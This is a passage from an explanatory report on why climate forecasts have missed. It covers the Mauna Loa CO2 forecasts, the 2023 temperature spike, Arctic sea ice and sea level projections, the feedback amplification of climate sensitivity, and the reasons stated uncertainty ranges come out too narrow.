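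Fires contributed to the CO2 rise above the forecast. Between January and September 2024 they released an estimated 1.6 to 2.2 PgC worldwide, 11–32% (roughly 0.1 to 0.5 PgC) more than the average for those months in the previous decade. Forests burned in Canada, which El Niño does not normally affect, and South American fires continued after El Niño's usual season of influence. If CO2 throughout the atmosphere had exceeded the forecast by as much as it did at Mauna Loa, the surplus would have been about 1.6 PgC, so the extra fire emissions in those months could account for at most a third of it. Some of the fire emissions may also already be counted in the land-use figures.

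Part of the forecast error may have been local to Mauna Loa. The station is in the northern hemisphere, where fire emissions were 26–44% above average, and smoke plumes take time to mix around the globe. The global average rose by 2.9 ppm according to satellite measurements, very close to the forecast, but surface stations around the world recorded the fastest global growth on record in 2024.

### Ten years of forecasts

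Comparing the forecasts from 2016 to 2025 with observations shows how often the observed value fell within the forecast's uncertainty range. The figures below come from *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues. The last column divides each error by the forecast's standard deviation.

| Year | Forecast rise (ppm) | Observed rise (ppm) | Error in standard deviations |
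|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.15 ± 0.53 | 3.39 | +0.9 |
| 2017 | 2.46 ± 0.61 | 2.31 | −0.5 |
| 2018 | 2.29 ± 0.59 | 2.00 | −1.0 |
| 2019 | 2.74 ± 0.58 | 2.90 | +0.6 |
| 2020 (original forecast) | 2.74 ± 0.57 | 2.52 | −0.8 |
| 2021 | 2.29 ± 0.55 | 2.10 | −0.7 |
| 2022 | 2.14 ± 0.52 | 2.11 | −0.1 |
| 2023 | 1.97 ± 0.52 | 2.57 | +2.3 |
| 2024 | 2.84 ± 0.54 | 3.58 | +2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.26 ± 0.56 | 2.68 | +1.5 |

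Eight of the ten outcomes fell inside the range. If the errors were independent and the true coverage were 95%, two or more misses in ten would occur about 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. The order of the errors is more informative. Every outcome up to 2022 was within one standard deviation, which would suggest that the ranges were if anything too wide, but the next three were well above the central estimate.

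The 2023 forecast missed for a different reason than the 2024 one. Its Pacific average covered April 2022 to March 2023, when La Niña prevailed, so the formula predicted a strong land sink. El Niño then developed unusually early and lasted for the rest of the year. In 2023, for the first time, the Pacific term made the forecast less accurate than one based on emissions alone.

In 2025 the Pacific was close to the forecast, with an average of −0.21 °C against a predicted −0.35 °C. Carbon dioxide still rose by more than the 2.40 ppm that the formula gives for emissions alone. Betts and colleagues suggest that processes other than El Niño may matter too. Their definition of the rise probably also contributed. They calculate it as the difference between two yearly averages, which includes growth during both years, so carbon that the land lost in late 2024 raised the 2025 figure even though the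 land was recovering by then.

### The land sink in 2025

Ciais, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Low latency global carbon budget reveals strong land sink recovery in 2025*, estimated the recovery both with three computer models of vegetation and with four atmospheric inversions, which work backwards from satellite measurements of carbon dioxide to where it was released or absorbed. Their net land figure includes deforestation and fires.

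| Net land uptake (PgC) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation models | −0.98 ± 0.51 | 2.04 ± 0.24 |
| Atmospheric inversions | 0.08 ± 0.51 | 2.68 ± 0.20 |

A negative value means that the land released carbon overall. The two methods give an average swing of 2.81 PgC in one year, more than a quarter of annual fossil emissions. Global growth in carbon dioxide, measured from the start to the end of each year, fell from 3.76 ppm in 2024 to 2.06 ppm in 2025 while fossil emissions kept rising. The change on land explains about four fifths of that drop.

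The rebound was large, but the sink itself was less exceptional. Ciais and colleagues put it 0.71 PgC above the 2015–2022 average. *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the Global Carbon Project's annual accounts, gives a land sink of 3.6 ± 0.9 PgC, which looks much larger than their estimate because it leaves out emissions from land-use change. Subtracting those emissions (1.2 PgC) gives 2.4 PgC, which agrees with Ciais and colleagues. The project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* describes the sink as back at its former level.

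The size of the 2024 collapse is less certain. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* put that year's land sink at 1.9 ± 1.1 PgC, but its estimates of the carbon going into the air, ocean and land together exceeded emissions by 1.7 PgC. Either the sinks were weaker than estimated or the atmosphere gained less. One satellite-based estimate partly supports the second explanation. It puts the 2024 growth in atmospheric CO2 lower, at 3.40 ppm, which would close roughly two fifths of the gap. A weaker land sink could close the rest.

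Ciais and colleagues also found that about 80% of the area that had lost the most carbon regained at least some of its uptake. The tropics recovered completely in both the vegetation models and the inversions, while the northern lands outside the tropics regained 60% in the models and 91% in the inversions. Much of the regained carbon went into leaves and litter, which decay quickly, so another hot year could release it.

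The recovery is evidence against a permanent failure of the land sink in 2023 and 2024, but it does not restore confidence in the old formula. Dong (2026) expects very hot, very wet spells to become more frequent and intense, and to cause larger swings in the carbon that soils and plants release. A formula that represents the land through Pacific temperatures alone would capture these swings only when they coincided with El Niño or La Niña.

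### The heat of 2023

Forecasters expected a warm 2023 but underestimated the heat by a wide margin. The Met Office forecast a global average 1.20 °C above the 1850–1900 level, with a range of 1.08 to 1.32 °C. Its temperature record later showed about 1.46 °C, more than a tenth of a degree above the top of that range. American analyses put the year 0.15 to 0.16 °C above the previous record, set in 2016, according to Eos. Most new records exceed the old one by hundredths of a degree.

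Gavin Schmidt, the Goddard Institute's director, told reporters that the state of the Pacific in spring is usually the best guide to the year's temperature. La Niña was still present in February and March 2023, which misled forecasters into expecting a relatively cool year.

Schmidt argued in *Nature* in March 2024 that El Niño and the other known influences left about 0.2 °C unexplained, which he called an "unprecedented knowledge gap". In the Los Angeles Times article *Humbling, and a bit worrying* (2024), he offered three possible explanations. Several natural variations might have coincided by chance, scientists might have misjudged the effect of known influences such as aerosols, or the climate system might be changing, so that past behaviour was no longer a reliable guide. He thought chance unlikely because natural variations had never combined to produce such a large jump.

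Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that the claim of unexplained warmth was "simply wrong". He compared 2023 with 2014–2016, when the world also moved from La Niña-like conditions to a major El Niño, and said the 2016 spike was even more of an outlier in some recent modelling. Scientists quoted in Woodwell Climate's *2023 was a weird weather year, wasn't it?* (2024) took a similar view. Zach Zobel of Woodwell said the temperature was well within the models' margin for natural variation, but he was surprised by how warm the North Atlantic and North Pacific were.

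Schmidt replied that the largest temperature departures in 2023 came between August and November, before El Niño peaked, whereas in the 1998 and 2016 events they came between February and April, after the peak. He said that the 2023 timing had not occurred before in the temperature record or in the models.

Much of the disagreement is about which test to apply. Schmidt was judging a forecast that used the known state of the Pacific, which gives a narrow range. Mann was comparing the year with the spread of climate model runs, each with its own random sequence of El Niños. That range is much wider, so the same temperature can fall inside it but outside the forecast's range. Schmidt accepted this, and told Axios, in *Scientist: 2023 heat may put world in "uncharted territory"* (2024), that long-term warming was proceeding as the models projected. Mann's argument adequately defends the models'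 long-term projections, but it does not explain the extra heat.

In *The 2023 global warming spike was driven by the El Niño–Southern Oscillation* (2024), Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and colleagues looked for year-to-year jumps in global temperature as large as that from 2022 to 2023 in model runs with no change in greenhouse gases or aerosols. Such jumps occurred in 1.6% of cases, but in about 10% when El Niño directly followed a long La Niña, as it did in 2023. They also pointed to a similar jump between 1976 and 1977. Their result makes chance a more plausible explanation than Schmidt allowed, provided that the models reproduce the real size of natural variations.

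### Clouds, ship fuel and the energy imbalance

Cleaner ship fuel was an early possible explanation for the heat of 2023, because burning ship fuel emits sulphur dioxide, which forms aerosols that cool the climate. New international limits on sulphur in the fuel took effect in January 2020, and Forster and colleagues estimate that sulphur dioxide emissions from shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020. The cut was about a tenth of 2019 sulphur dioxide emissions from all sources.

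Forster and colleagues attribute about 0.1 watts per square metre of added forcing between 2020 and 2025 to falling sulphur emissions from all sources. With a transient climate response of 1.8 °C, that would eventually add about 0.05 °C of warming, a quarter of Schmidt's 0.2 °C gap, and only some of it would have appeared by 2023. The 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai, which threw water vapour into the stratosphere, is a weaker candidate. Forster and colleagues estimate that it caused a small net warming, but other studies find a net cooling or almost no effect.

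Later research has concentrated on clouds. Helge Goessling and colleagues reported in *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo* (2025) that the Earth reflected a record-low share of sunlight in 2023. They traced most of the decline to fewer low clouds over the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes, and concluded that the decline could account for the missing 0.2 °C. Forster and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ceppi and others that also found less low cloud and linked this to the Earth's growing energy surplus, or energy imbalance.

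Earth's energy imbalance has grown faster than scientists expected. Satellite data show an increase of 0.44 ± 0.13 watts per square metre per decade between 2001 and 2025, while estimates from ocean warming give 0.30 ± 0.1. The two ranges overlap, but the difference matters for explaining the trend. The imbalance also rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and researchers are still investigating why.

Cleaner air could have caused the loss of cloud by reducing the number of particles on which droplets form. Natural shifts in ocean temperature could also have caused it, in which case the loss might reverse. Or warming itself could be reducing low cloud, which would make the loss a feedback and favour the higher estimates of climate response that Gyuleva and colleagues drew from satellite data. No study has yet established how much each cause contributed, and the record needed to do so is at risk because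 space agencies are retiring the satellites that measure Earth's energy imbalance.

The temperature came back towards the trend. Forster and colleagues estimated that the 2025 value had a likelihood of about one in four, given the level of human-caused warming, a weak La Niña and a warm phase of the Atlantic. They call 2025 a "normal" year. This fits a temporary spike on top of steady, fast warming better than it fits a sudden change in how the climate works. The fast warming still needs an explanation, and clouds may be part of it.

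### The El Niño of 2026

The El Niño of 2026 repeats some of the conditions of 2023. La Niña prevailed when the Met Office made its 2026 forecast in late 2025, as it had before the 2023 forecast, and a powerful El Niño then developed during 2026. The Met Office forecast a temperature 1.46 °C above the 1850–1900 level (Oman Observer, *Met Office: 2026 likely to be more than 1.4C warmer than 1850-1900*, 2025), with a range of 1.34 to 1.58 °C (Particle.news, *Met Office Forecasts 2026 Global Temperature Near 1.46°C*).

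The forecast cannot be settled until January 2027, when the annual average for 2026 is available. If this El Niño follows the pattern Schmidt described for 1998 and 2016, its largest effect on temperature would come in the months after it peaks, in 2027. If the heat instead arrived early, as it did in 2023, the 2023 timing would seem less likely to have been chance.

El Niño is already affecting carbon emissions. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from land-use change to rise from 4.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 to 5.1 billion in 2026. It attributes the increase to peat fires and forest degradation in Southeast Asia, where the onset of El Niño brought drier weather. *Forecasting carbon-risk hotspots ahead of the extreme 2026 El Niño* (2026) combined 51 runs of a seasonal forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with estimates of the land's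 response. On average, the runs showed a smaller loss of carbon uptake for July to December than in 2015 or 2023. The worst run showed a loss of 1.0 ± 0.3 PgC, similar to 2015, and the real loss could be even greater, according to the study.

The Met Office forecast a carbon dioxide rise of 2.37 ± 0.55 ppm for 2026. The forecast uses a Pacific average that ends in March 2026 and so reflects La Niña, which means it could have the same error as the 2023 forecast. Preliminary data in the *Global Carbon Budget 2026* put the year's global rise at 2.2 ppm, so there is no sign of that error so far.

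### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice shrinks to its yearly minimum in September. Scientists usually measure its extent, the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. In *Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast* (2007), Julienne Stroeve and colleagues compared the September record with the models used for the IPCC's 2007 report. The observed extent fell by 7.8% per decade between 1953 and 2006, while the models' average decline was 2.5%. Over 1979–2006, when satellite coverage was better, the figures were 9.1% and 5.4%. Few if any individual model runs matched the observed decline.

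The models probably underestimated the ice loss because their ice responded too weakly to warming and because winds and other natural variations also removed ice. In 2017 Qinghua Ding and colleagues attributed 30–50% of the September decline since 1979 to natural variability, mainly changes in summer winds over the Arctic. CMIP5 models came closer to the observed trend, but their average still fell short of it.

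Some scientists responded to the rapid loss with forecasts that instead overestimated it. Wieslaw Maslowski, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, projected in 2007 that summers would be ice-free by 2013. In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012), Maslowski and colleagues extrapolated the rate of ice volume loss since the mid-1990s and got a date of 2016, plus or minus three years, for ice-free summers. Peter Wadhams, of the University of Cambridge, predicted an ice-free summer in 2015 or 2016.

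Researchers usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice remain. The lowest September extent up to 2025 was about 3.4 million, in 2012, and the 2025 minimum was about 4.6 million. In 2019, the last year of Maslowski's range, several million square kilometres remained. Maslowski and colleagues had noted that their date was highly uncertain and described it as a lower bound on when the ice might disappear. News coverage of the early dates often left out that qualification.

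The loss has since slowed sharply. Mark England and colleagues, in *Surprising, but not unexpected, multi-decadal pause in Arctic sea ice loss* (2025), found no statistically significant decline in September ice area from 2005 to 2024. Pauses of that size appeared in about 20% of model runs, including runs with high emissions. England's team concluded that natural variability had offset much of the loss caused by warming. Extrapolating from the steep decline before 2012 treated a temporary acceleration as the long-term rate, and extrapolating from the years since 2005 would underestimate that rate.

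In 2016, Dirk Notz and Stroeve found a firmer basis for projection: September ice area had shrunk almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, by about 3 square metres per tonne. Most models simulated a smaller loss. At the observed rate, another 1,000 billion tonnes would remove the September ice. With emissions of about 40 billion tonnes a year, that would happen around 2040, although natural variability could move the date by years in either direction.

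Antarctic sea ice expanded slightly from 1979 to 2014, although most climate models showed it shrinking. It then fell to record lows, including one in 2023. Alex Hall, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested in *Humbling, and a bit worrying* that the darker ocean exposed by the ice loss had added to that year's heat.

### Sea level

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the end of the twenty-first, depending on the emissions scenario. The range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because scientists did not understand these changes well enough to model them.

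Ice sheets lose mass when their surface melts and when glaciers carry ice into the sea. Floating shelves at the coast hold many of these glaciers back. When warm water thins a shelf or a shelf breaks up, the glaciers behind it speed up, as satellites recorded after the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica collapsed in 2002. The IPCC's models included surface melting and a fixed contribution from recent ice flow, but they could not simulate further acceleration. The IPCC estimated that the upper ends of its ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow grew in line with temperature. It also said that it could not rule out a larger rise, so 0.59 metres was not an upper limit.

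Satellites have measured global sea level since 1993, which has allowed researchers to check the projections. Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave found in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012) that the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, about 60% faster than the IPCC's central projection of 2.0. Benjamin Hamlington and colleagues later estimated that the rate had roughly doubled, from 2.1 millimetres a year in 1993 to 4.5 in 2023.

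An older projection was more accurate over a longer period. In *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (2025), Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues examined the IPCC's second report, from the mid-1990s. The report's mid-range projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. However, the projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by at least a centimetre in total. The overall figure was close because these errors offset each other, as errors did in Mitchell's temperature projection of 1970.

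Later projections include ice flow and perform better. Several studies have found that the IPCC's 2013 ranges cover the observed total rise, although Thomas Slater and colleagues reported in 2020 that ice sheet losses were following the upper end. In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also said that a rise of nearly 2 metres was possible if ice sheets became unstable, but did not estimate how likely that was. Its main range therefore still depends on processes that scientists cannot yet quantify.

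### Four causes of error

Four kinds of error account for most of these misses, and several cases involve more than one.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Would more years of data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | La Niña conditions in the 2023 forecasts of temperature and carbon dioxide | Yes, once forecasters enter the new conditions |
| Natural variability | Part of the 2023 heat; the speed of Arctic ice loss before 2012 and its slowdown since | Mostly, because variations tend to average out over decades |
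| Omitted process | Faster ice flow in the 2007 sea-level range; fires outside El Niño's reach in the 2024 carbon dioxide forecast | Only if modellers add the process |
| Extrapolated statistics | Early dates for an ice-free Arctic; a land sink tied to Pacific temperature by past behaviour | Only if the old relationship still holds |

A wrong input or an El Niño can spoil a forecast for one year but have little effect on warming by 2050. An omitted process that strengthens with warming matters much more for claims about temperature after net zero. Ice flow was one such process, and thawing permafrost could be another.

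Most of the forecasts that missed in these cases underestimated change, but the cases are a poor guide to how often that happens. They are well known because the outcomes were surprising. Accurate forecasts, such as the Met Office's CO2 forecast for 2022, which missed by 0.03 ppm, don't prompt studies to explain them.

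## Why stated ranges come out too narrow

Feedbacks cause much of the uncertainty in long-term warming. Because they reinforce one another, small errors in estimating them become large errors in temperature, and warming can exceed an estimate by more than it can fall short. A range can also be too narrow because all the models behind it lack a process, as with ice flow in the 2007 sea-level range. It can also be too narrow because the models are not fully independent of one another.

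### How feedbacks multiply warming

If carbon dioxide doubled and nothing else changed, the surface would eventually warm by about 1.2 °C. In practice this direct warming causes further changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and snow and ice retreat. The feedback factor f is the fraction of total warming that feedbacks supply, so

total warming = direct warming + f × total warming

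which rearranges to

total warming = direct warming / (1 − f)

With 1.2 °C of direct warming, a feedback factor f of 0.5 gives 2.4 °C, 0.6 gives 3.0 °C and 0.7 gives 4.0 °C. An error of 0.1 in either direction from 0.6 therefore lowers the estimated warming by 0.6 °C or raises it by 1.0 °C. As f approaches 1, the estimate grows without limit.

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) used the formula to explain why scientists had hardly narrowed their estimates of it in thirty years. They took feedback factors from two earlier studies, each of a different set of climate models. The table gives their averages and standard deviations.

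| Feedback | Colman 2003 | Soden and Held 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour, with changes in how fast air cools with height | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Clouds | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Snow and ice | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Total (f) | 0.70 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |

Clouds contribute most of the uncertainty, although water vapour is the larger feedback.

The warming from several feedbacks is not the sum of what each would cause alone, even though their feedback factors add. In Colman's figures, water vapour alone would add 0.9 °C to the direct warming, clouds 0.2 °C, and snow and ice 0.1 °C, which total about 1.3 °C if summed before rounding. Acting together they add 2.8 °C, because each responds to the warming that the others cause.

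For the same reason, the effect of leaving out a feedback depends on the strength of the others. An illustrative missing feedback of 0.03 would add 0.15 °C if the rest summed to 0.5 and 0.44 °C if they summed to 0.7. Carbon from thawing permafrost is not part of climate sensitivity, which assumes a fixed doubling of carbon dioxide. But the same algebra applies to the warming from a given amount of emissions, because the released gas adds forcing roughly in proportion to the warming.

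### Roe and Baker's argument and its critics

Roe and Baker assumed that errors in f follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If f averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the median sensitivity is 3.4 °C and the 90% range runs from 2.1 to 8.6 °C. They concluded that better knowledge of individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. They also predicted that the next IPCC report would give much the same range as the 2007 report's 2 to 4.5 °C, and it did, with the 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* giving 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

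Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, called Roe and Baker's conclusion a mathematical artefact. Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty in f by its standard deviation, but had judged uncertainty in warming largely by the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C. That probability is zero when f is known exactly. It rises as f becomes less certain, levels off and then falls, because a very wide distribution puts more of its weight beyond 8 °C. Hannart and colleagues calculated that it stays between 18% and 20% while the standard deviation of f doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. By ordinary measures of spread, uncertainty in warming shrinks at least in proportion to uncertainty in f.

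Roe and Baker's own formula supports the critics on this point. Halving the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the 90% range from 2.1–8.6 °C to 2.6–4.9 °C and cuts the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C from 26% to 10%. Lowering the standard deviation only to 0.10 still leaves a 20% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C.

The lopsided shape of the climate sensitivity range is harder to dismiss. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, measured it by dividing the distance from the median to the top of the 90% range by the distance from the median to the bottom. This ratio is 4.0 for the model-based estimate and falls to 2 only if the standard deviation of the feedback factor f drops to 0.07.

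They found an even higher ratio, 6.0, when they estimated sensitivity from observations without using feedback factors. That method divides observed warming by the forcing that the climate has already responded to, then scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide. They used a warming of 0.76 °C and a forcing of 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre, which give a sensitivity of about 3.1 °C. If the forcing were one standard deviation higher, the sensitivity would be 1.9 °C, and if it were one lower, 8.0 °C. Dividing by an uncertain number produces the long tail of high sensitivities, much as dividing by 1 − f does.

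The IPCC's 2021 report narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5–4 °C by combining evidence on feedbacks with the temperature record and ancient climates. Roe and Armour had expected progress on the hot tail to come from combining estimates this way, or from comparing models with observations in more detail than global averages allow. They also cautioned against giving much weight to the tail's exact shape, because very high sensitivities take the longest to show up in temperatures. The transient climate response matters more for warming by 2050, and the IPCC's range for it is symmetric around the best estimate.

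### Three meanings of "non-linear"

Writers on climate often call feedbacks non-linear, and they may mean any of three things.

The amplification described above makes warming hard to estimate, because warming rises ever more steeply as f increases. But as long as f is fixed, warming stays proportional to forcing and doesn't accelerate. If one doubling of carbon dioxide brings 3.0 °C, a second brings another 3.0 °C.

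Warming can also steepen if the feedback factor f grows with temperature. If f rose from 0.60 to 0.65 after the first doubling of CO₂, the second would cause about 3.4 °C of warming. Feedbacks can also weaken as the planet warms, and if they weakened enough, the high-warming tail of the estimates would disappear. Zaliapin and Ghil argued in *Another look at climate sensitivity* (2010) that the supposedly irreducible uncertainty appears only in essentially linear systems.

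Roe and Baker (2011) answered in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* with twelve simulations from eight earlier studies. Feedbacks weakened with warming in eight and strengthened in four. The strongest weakening would lower Roe and Armour's ratio only from 4.0 to 2.8, and removing the lopsidedness would take a weakening about twenty times as strong. Zaliapin and Ghil's *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment* (2011) defended the search for reliable predictions and the use of both linear and non-linear methods. The simulations support Roe and Baker's position for the feedbacks those models contained, but give no information about feedbacks the models lacked.

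The third meaning is a threshold, a point beyond which part of the system, such as an ice shelf that breaks up, changes state and may not change back when forcing falls. Roe and Baker saw little support in the research for global thresholds of practical concern within the range of climates people can reasonably expect. Their claim is about global temperature and doesn't rule out regional thresholds. These are especially hard to include in a stated range, because observations from before the change may give little warning of it.

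### How coverage fails

A 90% range taken from a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the central estimate. Its coverage falls below 90% if the central estimate is wrong or the true spread is larger than stated. The table shows by how much.

| Error in the forecast | Actual coverage of a "90%" range |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Truth shifted by half a standard deviation | 86% |
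| Truth shifted by one standard deviation | 74% |
| Truth shifted by two standard deviations | 36% |
| True spread 1.25 times the stated one | 81% |
| True spread 1.5 times the stated one | 73% |
| True spread twice the stated one | 59% |
| Shift of one standard deviation and spread 1.5 times | 63% |

Suppose a stated 90% range, based on a normal distribution, omits a process that raises outcomes by one standard deviation. The top of the range is then only 0.645 standard deviations above the true centre and the bottom is 2.645 below it, so the range contains 74% of outcomes. If the centre is right but the true spread is 1.5 times the stated one, both ends of the range are 1.097 true standard deviations from the centre, so the range contains 73%.

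Omitting a process and understating the spread produce almost the same number of misses, so telling them apart requires the direction of the misses as well as the pass rate. If the omitted process raises outcomes, nearly all the misses fall above the range, while an understated spread divides them evenly above and below. The early temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored missed in both directions, which is closer to the pattern for an understated spread. The 2007 sea-level projection omitted a process.

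### Why climate models are not a random sample

Climate models are not independent, though researchers often estimate uncertainty from the spread of a set of models as if they were. Modelling centres borrow code from one another. French, British and Italian centres, for example, use the ocean model NEMO. Modellers also adjust uncertain settings to match the same observations, and they tend to leave out the same poorly understood processes.

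Shared errors limit how much adding models can improve accuracy. If the errors of 30 models had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average would be only about as accurate as the average of three independent models. The spread among the models would not reflect the shared error, because it shifts all their results together.

Model ranges may also be too narrow because modellers adjust their models towards the same observed climate. In *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, Huybers (2010) examined 12 model runs used for the IPCC's 2007 report. Those with stronger cloud feedbacks tended to have weaker feedbacks from snow and ice and from water vapour. With these offsets, the 95% range for climate sensitivity was 2.1–5.5 °C. When Huybers removed them, it widened to 1.9–8.0 °C. The narrower range is justified if the real climate has such offsets, but it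 is too narrow if they come from modellers' adjustments.

Roe and Armour noted that the models in the 2007 report also covered too little of the uncertainty in observed forcing. Models that reproduce past warming with too narrow a range of forcings will have too narrow a range of feedbacks.

A range can even shrink because researchers have stopped counting a source of uncertainty. In 2013 the IPCC gave narrower ranges for high-emission scenarios than it had in 2007, and explained that this was because the new scenarios specified carbon dioxide concentrations. The older scenarios specified emissions, so their ranges included uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide the land and ocean would absorb.

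### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The IPCC allows for some of these problems through its wording. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and summarises the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, without a probability. Likelihood is a probability:

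| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2013 the IPCC judged that the real temperature at the end of the century was only "likely" to fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its models, a range that contains 90% of their results. If "likely" meant exactly 66%, the true spread would be about 1.7 times the spread of the models. But the term covers anything from 66% to 100%, so readers cannot tell how much wider than the models' range the IPCC thought the true range was.

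The allowance affects the estimated chance of exceeding 2 °C. In RCP2.6, the lowest of the report's four scenarios, the models projected 0.3 to 1.7 °C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. Adding the 0.61 °C of warming since 1850–1900 that had already occurred by 1986–2005 puts the midpoint at about 1.6 °C. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 2 °C would be 18% if the range contained 90% of outcomes and 30% if it contained 66%. The IPCC called exceeding 2 °C in this scenario "unlikely", which fits both figures.

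### Do assessments lean towards caution?

Some researchers argue that scientific assessments are too cautious, so their ranges are too low as well as too narrow. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) wrote in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. One of their examples, excerpted in the online magazine Grist, is that the IPCC's 2007 report allowed for warming to weaken natural carbon stores but estimated the uncertainty largely from models that left out permafrost and made similar assumptions about how soils respond to heat.

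Forecasts of ozone loss are a precedent. From 1974, scientists projected the loss with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models omitted reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to be necessary to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985.

In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report's volume on physical science, and her colleagues called the article misleading and pointed to the summary's written caveats about ice flow. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that numbers in a prominent table differ from qualifications in the text.

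Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, examined earlier reviews of IPCC projections and found underestimates more often than overestimates. They attributed the pattern to "erring on the side of least drama", a habit in which norms of restraint lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Interviews and case studies suggest how scientists might become cautious about making alarming predictions. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic hole, told interviewers that scientists' best guesses for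 many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published.

The interviews show that some scientists felt this pressure, but not how much it changed the published numbers. The reviews are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent reviews would be, because several evaluated the same few variables over mostly the same years. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged some of this overlap. They also acknowledged that the IPCC's 1990 report had projected too much warming.

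Other evidence points against a general bias. The IPCC's 2013 report found that carbon dioxide, temperature and sea level had generally stayed well within the range of its earlier projections, while methane and nitrous oxide had risen less than its scenarios assumed. Many of the newest climate models warm too fast, and forecasts that the Arctic would soon be ice-free were too alarming.

The climate scientist James Annan made the opposite complaint about climate sensitivity. According to the Skeptical Science contributor dana1981 (2013), he criticised the IPCC for keeping a long tail of high values. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Annan and Julia Hargreaves traced such tails partly to the use of a uniform prior in many studies. A uniform prior assumes, before considering the data, that every sensitivity within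 some limits is equally plausible.

A uniform prior on climate sensitivity strongly favours high values, even though it sounds neutral. If every sensitivity from 1.2 to 10 °C is equally plausible, 62% of the probability lies above 4.5 °C before any evidence comes in. If the prior is instead uniform over the feedback factors that give sensitivities in that range, the figure is 17%. Where the data are weak, much of this difference remains in the final estimate.

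The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Brysse and colleagues make. Projections tend to be too low when scientists leave out a process that amplifies change, as with ice sheets and permafrost. They have often been too high when the errors came from emissions assumptions, high model sensitivity or statistical choices.

### Overconfidence in expert judgement

Experts can also state too narrow a range even when their estimates don't lean high or low. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier published values. They added that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works.

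Research in other fields has found similar overconfidence. Over ten years, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American finance executives for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain stock market returns. The actual returns fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light had repeatedly understated their errors. Weather forecasters do much better. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained.

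One likely reason for the difference is that weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, whereas nobody who issues a projection for 2100 will see the result in time to adjust. Climate scientists are more like the physicists in this respect, though they can check their methods on projections from previous decades.

### What each remedy buys

The simplest remedy is to widen the range by judgement, which works even if experts do not know which error they have made. If an omitted process shifts the truth by one standard deviation, a range about 40% wider restores 90% coverage. Widening the range by a factor of 1.7, as the IPCC's 2013 wording implies, would raise coverage to 97%. The wider forecast is less informative, since half of the added width is on the side where the truth is unlikely to be. If experts know the direction of the omission, they can extend only that end.

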